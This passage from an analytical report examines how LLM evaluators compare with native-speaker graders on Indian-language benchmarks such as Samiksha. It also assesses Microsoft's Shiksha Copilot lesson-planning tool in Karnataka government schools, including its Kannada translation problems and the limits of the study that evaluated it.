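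Newer tests address some of these issues. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, includes BharatBBQ, an Indian adaptation of an existing test of social bias. The experience in Kannauj is a reason to have local people check such test items before anyone draws conclusions from the scores.

### Samiksha and the GPT-5 paradox

Samiksha, a joint project of Karya, Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project, involves local people from the start. Charities and other civil society groups suggest topics, and native speakers write the questions and grade the answers. One question in the health pilot was whether someone with low blood pressure can fast for the festival of Shivratri.

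For the pilot in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) collected 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam and asked three models to answer them. Two LLM evaluators, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, gave nearly all the answers close to full marks. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with human graders' scores. Scores clustered near the top of the scale tend to correlate weakly with other scores, so the 0.13 partly reflects the same leniency that Hada and colleagues had found two years earlier.

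The full benchmark followed in 2026. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, contains more than 23,000 questions on health, law, education and finance in 11 languages, including Indian English. Native speakers made 150,000 assessments of 14 models, and four LLM evaluators made more than a million. Kendall's tau between the human and machine rankings was only 0.27, which means the two rankings placed about 64% of model pairs in the same order.

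That is far below Pariksha's 0.76, but it doesn't show that LLM evaluators got worse. Pariksha included small models that sometimes wrote gibberish, which made them easy to rank last. In Samiksha, the human scores of the best and worst models differed by only 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 3.

LLM evaluators and human graders disagreed most over GPT-5, which the LLMs ranked first and the humans ranked last. Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox". They found GPT-5's answers wordy, full of jargon and poorly adapted to India, and suspect that LLM evaluators reward these traits.

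But people put GPT-5 last only when they scored answers one at a time. When they compared answers in pairs, it came second of the 14, and first in Kannada and Telugu. Much of the paradox therefore comes from the difference between these two methods of human evaluation. Direct scoring took marks off for specific faults, such as excessive length or poor word choice, so a long, clumsy answer could lose marks and still be more useful than one with little substance.

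This complicates the proposed remedy. The team gave two LLM evaluators examples of human scores to learn from. The Sarvam-M evaluator's tau with the human ranking rose by 80%, a more encouraging result than the earlier one with GPT-4. GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in its ranking, which is closer to people's direct scores but further from their pairwise choices. Anyone who calibrates an evaluator against human judgement therefore has to choose which of these two measures to use.

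### How much to automate

The case for LLM evaluators is strongest during development. A team that changes its model every few days can't wait for human graders each time, and no one could afford to have people make the million or so judgements that Samiksha got from machines. An LLM evaluator will usually detect when a new version produces much worse Tamil.

Human grading is cheaper than its reputation suggests, however. Karya's *Evaluating AI Across Agriculture and Law Using Community and Expert Input* reports that 90,000 evaluations took three weeks. If Pariksha's graders received 10 rupees per judgement, wages came to about 910,000 rupees, or roughly $11,000 at the time. Training and management cost extra, but a government or large company could easily afford the total before releasing a product to millions of people.

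In the 2025 talk *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, Sitaram advised using LLM evaluators sparingly and only after comparing them with people. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) also reports that their performance varies significantly with the setting and the quality being assessed. Even so, *Inspect India Evals* uses an LLM evaluator for its test of Indian cultural knowledge, the area where Pariksha found that LLM evaluators agreed least with people. Its scoring guides may help by specifying what the evaluator should look for, but the ministry would need native speakers' scores to know whether they do.

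Hamna and colleagues propose that LLM evaluators rank and sort answers in bulk while people check the most important or risky ones. This sorting can miss dangerous answers, because an answer that the evaluator wrongly gives full marks will not be passed on to a person. Human graders therefore also need to see a random sample of the answers the evaluator approved.

Comparing results across developers is harder still. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that no Indic benchmark had become a common standard. For example, Sarvam AI reports human preferences for its 105-billion-parameter model on a test called IndiVibe, while BharatGen reports results on other tests for PARAM-1.

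Being a native speaker is not enough to grade answers to medical questions either. The pilot's graders found it hard to judge accuracy, so graders in the full Samiksha said whether they would trust an answer, and people can trust a wrong answer. Bhat and colleagues also held workshops with 11 experts from six civil society groups. The health experts warned that a chatbot should not suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor about an urgent problem, because a frightened patient may choose the remedy and put off the visit. A lay grader could easily mark an answer that offers both as complete and considerate.

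## Project VeLLM and Shiksha Copilot in Indian government schools

Project VeLLM, short for "uniVersal Empowerment with Large Language Models", was the laboratory's attempt to turn its language research into software that people could use. Microsoft Research's *Project VeLLM* (2023) lists five research problems that the team saw as barriers to making LLMs work for everyone:

- multilingual language models, including evaluations such as MEGA
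- responsible AI and safety across languages and cultures
- multimodal models, which handle images or speech as well as text
- knowledge representation and grounding, which means basing a model's answers on trusted material
- cost and optimization

On the Microsoft Research panel in 2024, Ganu said VeLLM offered shared building blocks for problems that recur across fields, such as undigitised source material, so that someone making a health assistant, for example, would not have to start from scratch.

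By late June 2026 Microsoft Research had marked the project as concluded, without giving a reason. Its first and best-documented product is Shiksha Copilot, an assistant that helps teachers plan lessons. (Shiksha means education in Sanskrit.)

### Why start with teachers

Ganu said on the panel that the team deliberately started with teachers rather than students. The teacher is the expert in the loop and sees the model's output before the class does. Students benefit through the teacher at first, and the team could "eventually" build something for them directly.

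A science teacher has a good chance of noticing a wrong explanation of photosynthesis that an eleven-year-old would very likely miss. But Shiksha Copilot exists because teachers are short of time, and this safeguard only works if they have time to check what it produces.

The team also added Microsoft's content filters and built-in prompts, which are meant to keep out inappropriate material, such as racial or caste-related content. In a Microsoft Research blog post, Ganu also listed red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and simulated jailbreaks, which try to bypass a model's rules. She said these measures were meant to ensure that the tool "consistently produces factual and trustworthy content". They are better suited to making content trustworthy than factual. A filter for offensive text won't catch a multiple-choice question with the wrong answers, the kind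 of error reviewers later found repeatedly.

### From textbook to lesson plan

Microsoft's partner was the Sikshana Foundation, a charity that has worked in Karnataka's public schools for more than 22 years. It began by asking 29 teachers what they needed. They wanted lesson plans that followed the state syllabus, worked in classrooms with little equipment, and used the "5E" format that Karnataka's education department requires (Engage, Explore, Explain, Elaborate and Evaluate). In this format, students investigate a topic before the teacher formally explains it.

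Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Shiksha Copilot*, describe how the system produces a plan. Ganu is one of the paper's nine authors.

1. Software scans textbooks for grades 5 to 10 in science, mathematics, social science and English. It splits the text into pieces of 512 tokens and indexes them by chapter, so that a search can find passages by meaning.
2. An LLM drafts the learning objectives for a lesson. A curator, who is an experienced or student teacher with a degree in the subject, corrects and extends them.
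3. Using RAG, the system gives the relevant textbook passages to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes the five phases in order, with activities and test questions.
4. The curator reviews the English plan block by block.
5. A much smaller model, Sarvam-1, translates the approved plan into Kannada. The team had fine-tuned it on matching sentences from English and Kannada textbooks, along with other translations, including lesson plans that local teachers prepared.
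6. A second curator corrects the Kannada.
7. The teacher opens the plan, makes a copy and changes it to suit the class.

Splitting the work between GPT-4o and Sarvam-1 is a practical example of the mix of large and small models that Ganu asked about on the panel.

For a grade 10 lesson on the reflection of light, the LLM generated three basic objectives, such as "Understand the concept of reflection of light". The curator replaced them with seven, adding the differences between concave and convex mirrors and the images each forms. Curators said that once the objectives were good, the plan usually needed little work. RAG keeps a plan close to the textbook, but in this case a person had to decide what the lesson should cover.

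Teachers liked the local examples. One plan explained rusting through the salty air of coastal Karnataka, and the lesson on reflection includes a question about how architects used pools of water in front of temples. But the system generates lesson plans for the whole state, and some teachers said that examples from the other side of Karnataka meant little to their students. Material labelled "beginner" could require number skills that a grade 6 class was still learning. One mathematics teacher trusted AI to get the geography right but not to deliver an effective lesson, because "it doesn't know the background of my students".

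A teacher can prepare a plan on a phone and then use it in class without a connection or a projector. To make this possible, the team favoured activities that need almost no materials, such as clapping for consonants and tapping the head for vowels. Teachers disliked the lack of pictures in the plans, especially for topics such as parallelograms and photosynthesis, and still had to search for images and videos themselves.

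### The early pilot

Microsoft reported the first results, from a trial of the tool by 30 teachers in 30 Karnataka schools, in *India’s schoolteachers are drafting better lesson plans faster, thanks to a copilot*. Most of those who responded said planning a lesson had taken an hour or more and now took 5 to 15 minutes. Ninety per cent said the plans needed only minor changes, if any.

These figures come from a feature article about Microsoft's own product. The article doesn't say how many teachers responded or what they were asked. According to the Microsoft Research post, one teacher's time per lesson plan fell from 60–90 minutes to 60–90 seconds. A model takes roughly that long to write a plan, which leaves no time for an expert in the loop to read it.

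Teachers in this pilot generated three or four plans a week themselves. For the larger deployment, the team had curators prepare plans in advance, which moved most of the checking from teachers to curators, who had time set aside for it.

### The Karnataka study

In October 2024, Karnataka's education department signed an agreement with the foundation and Microsoft Research India. According to The Hindu's *Karnataka launches AI-powered digital assistant for teachers*, the first stage was to train 1,000 teachers. The state's education minister, Madhu Bangarappa, said in Deccan Herald's *AI to train govt school teachers to improve learning outcomes* that the assistant would improve students' learning outcomes.

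Dennison and colleagues studied the deployment from December 2024 to March 2025. It involved 23 curators and 1,043 teachers in 757 schools. Government officials helped select the teachers, who had three hours of training and then support from one of four mentors.

Only 146 of the teachers could use AI to rewrite lesson plans, generate new ones or answer questions in a chat. The foundation chose them based on their activity on the platform and gave them access gradually, partly to control costs. The other 86% got finished plans that had been written with the help of AI and checked, and that they could edit by hand. In the final month, they also got a tool for generating question papers.

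The researchers analysed usage logs and interviewed 17 curators, 22 teachers and all four mentors. They also surveyed teachers before and after, receiving 601 complete replies to the first survey and 406 to the second. The 406 matched replies cover 39% of the teachers. Teachers with full AI access made up 24% of this group but 14% of all participants, so the survey results over-represent the keener users.

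### English plans and Kannada plans

| | English | Kannada |
|---|---|---|
| Curated plans analysed | 965 | 26 |
| Blocks that curators changed | 4.1% | 94.4% |
| Changes to formatting only | 70.7% | 2.5% |
| Copies that teachers made | 4,064 | 1,480 |
| Teachers' ratings of "very good" | 87% | 81% |

Curators rated 96% of the English blocks suitable for the classroom without changes, but they rewrote almost everything in Kannada. The lessons were well structured, but the translation was too literal, and long sentences often became incoherent. The translation used a word for spectacles instead of mirrors and got the word for multiplication wrong. Mathematics was the worst subject. Curators changed 99% of its blocks, probably because Kannada mathematical terms are rare in everyday speech.

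The Kannada figure comes from only 26 plans, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but an edit rate this high is unlikely to be due to chance. The figure measures only the translation step, and the study did not test other models or have one write a plan directly in Kannada, so it does not show what the best LLM could do in the language. Dennison and colleagues acknowledge that they started in English for practical reasons, and that this could carry English ways of organising knowledge into Kannada lessons. MEGA had raised a similar worry about translation.

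After the curators' corrections, teachers rated the Kannada plans nearly as highly as the English ones. This is the study's best evidence for putting an expert in the loop, though the expert who made the difference was the curator. Kannada plans were still in short supply. Every school taught in Kannada, and some also had English classes, yet almost three quarters of the plans teachers copied were in English. Some Kannada-medium teachers used English plans because no Kannada version existed.

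The 4.1% figure may overstate how reliable the English plans are. Only one curator reviewed each plan. Individual curators changed between 0% and 17% of the blocks, and this share depended more on the curator than on the subject.

The sample plan printed in the paper, on the reflection of light, still has mistakes after curation. It lists shaving mirrors as a use of magnified real images, but a shaving mirror forms a virtual image, and a real one would show the face upside down. A multiple-choice question asks which option is not a use of convex mirrors, and two of the four options are correct answers. One plan isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but curators were supposed to catch errors like these, and a student could lose marks because of the second.

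### Lesson plans as paperwork

Teachers in Karnataka have to submit written lesson plans to the authorities. Plans from colleagues or training courses rarely used the 5E format, so teachers rewrote them, often by hand because many had no computer. This took 45 to 90 minutes per plan. With Shiksha Copilot, most teachers finished a plan in under 15 minutes, and 88% of the teachers used it on a phone.

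Much of this work had little to do with teaching. One English teacher with 18 years' experience said teachers submit the same plans every year "just for records" and teach much more than the plans contain. Some officials refused printed plans because they believed writing by hand makes teachers think about the content. Teachers in those schools could use the AI's plan as a reference and write it out by hand.

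About 61% of users opened the tool on only one day, when they made an average of 2.6 plans for the ten-week term. That pattern fits meeting a filing deadline better than preparing lessons daily. But teachers reported using the activities and test questions in class, and several said their lessons had become less lecture-based. Mentors also saw more activities. Users with access to the chat features mostly asked for test questions.

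Dennison and colleagues treat relief from paperwork as the main reason teachers adopted the tool, which seems right. If so, the education department could get some of the same benefit by asking for fewer plans. The tool did not reduce other administrative work or ease staff shortages. One teacher described a school where three teachers handled seven classes.

### Did it save two hours a week?

Teachers reported spending 2.02 fewer hours a week on lesson planning after the deployment. Stress from teaching demands fell by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale, which the researchers call a small effect.

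Users reported saving more time than their logged use of the tool can account for. They made about 5.4 plans each during the whole study. If a plan had previously taken 90 minutes, the top of the reported range, and now took no time, each user would have saved about 8 hours. The reported saving of two hours a week comes to 20 hours over a ten-week term. Teachers who used the tool on several days made 9.8 plans on average, which would save at most 15 hours, but the more active users reported saving 2.64 hours a week, or about 26 hours over the term.

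Some of the difference may be time that teachers no longer spent searching for activities, but some may be unrelated to the tool. The second survey came three months after deployment, near the end of the school year, when teachers have fewer lessons left to plan. Teachers may also have wanted to please the mentors who had trained them, since they received the survey through WhatsApp groups the mentors ran, although the researchers promised confidentiality.

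The study describes no comparison group, so readers can't tell which of these explanations is right. Because the foundation trained teachers in phases, the researchers could have surveyed teachers still waiting for training at the same time of year. A second group using 5E plans written entirely by people would have shown how much the AI added. Five of the nine authors, including Ganu, worked at Microsoft Research, which built the tool, so an outside evaluation would also help.

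Nor did the researchers measure student learning, as they acknowledge, so the minister's promise of better learning outcomes remains untested.

### Will teachers forget how to plan?

A teacher who stops writing lesson plans may lose the skill or never acquire it, a concern that teachers themselves raised. One joked that she might "stop thinking about the topics" because the AI answered so quickly.

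Teachers, as the experts in the loop, could override the AI, but the logs show that they changed only 85 of the 5,542 plans they copied, or 1.5%. Dennison and colleagues argue that teachers did not accept the plans blindly. In interviews, teachers described choosing among the activities, adding material from colleagues and training courses, and adapting the lesson in their heads without typing the changes in. They had worked this way before they had AI, when the written plan was often a formality.

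This answer is convincing for experienced teachers, but the teachers interviewed had an average of 16 years' experience, and none had fewer than seven. The researchers also found that newer teachers tended to follow written plans more closely. A first-year teacher has the most to gain from a detailed plan but may also be the least able to notice when it is wrong. Three months is too short to tell whether anyone's skills declined.

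### Who paid, and who did the correcting

The Sikshana Foundation used philanthropic grants to pay for the curators, the deployment and the use of the models. The researchers don't report a cost per plan, which matters for expansion because the Kannada results depended on people rewriting nearly every block. A state government would have to pay for that work as well as the software.

Dennison and colleagues suggest letting teachers share the work, so that one teacher's correction reaches everyone. Many teachers wanted to share activities that had worked in their classrooms. But they recorded changes in fewer than 2% of their own copies, mostly for lack of time, so under a shared system, corrections would need to be much easier to make or teachers would need time to enter them. Someone would also need to check the corrections.

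### Telangana and Project Gecko

According to Ganu's current Microsoft Research profile, Shiksha Copilot is deployed for secondary and higher secondary government school teachers across Telangana. The profile doesn't include the number of teachers or any results. The Karnataka study is a limited guide to how the tool will perform there. Telangana's main language is Telugu, so the Kannada corrections won't transfer, and the study stopped at grade 10, before higher secondary school. If the Telangana version produces lesson plans in Telugu, the most useful figure to publish would be how much of each plan reviewers had to change.

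Her profile also lists Project Gecko, which applies similar ideas in India and East Africa. Microsoft Research announced it in November 2025, with a first phase focused on farming in Kenya and India, according to HapaKenya's *Microsoft launches AI to empower farmers with speech models* (2025). Its main partner is Digital Green, a development organisation. Digital Green's assistant, Farmer.Chat, lets farmers ask questions aloud in languages such as Kikuyu and draws on videos that farming communities have made.

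Microsoft Research's *Project Gecko* lists outputs that other developers can inspect: speech recognition models for six languages, a public leaderboard that compares 53 models across 61 African languages, and several practical guides for building multilingual systems. It also reports "measurable improvements" in response quality, usability and trust from pilots in Kenya, but does not give the measurements.

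The team is examining whether VeLLM's platform can serve as a model for other projects, so some of that work may outlast VeLLM. Gecko's role in schools is less clear. The project page mentions current deployments in education but later calls education a future domain. In the April 2026 Microsoft feature *Building AI that works for everyone starts with language*, Ray includes education in Gecko's early work. Ganu's profile lists Shiksha Copilot and Gecko separately, so the Karnataka results shouldn't count as evidence for Gecko.
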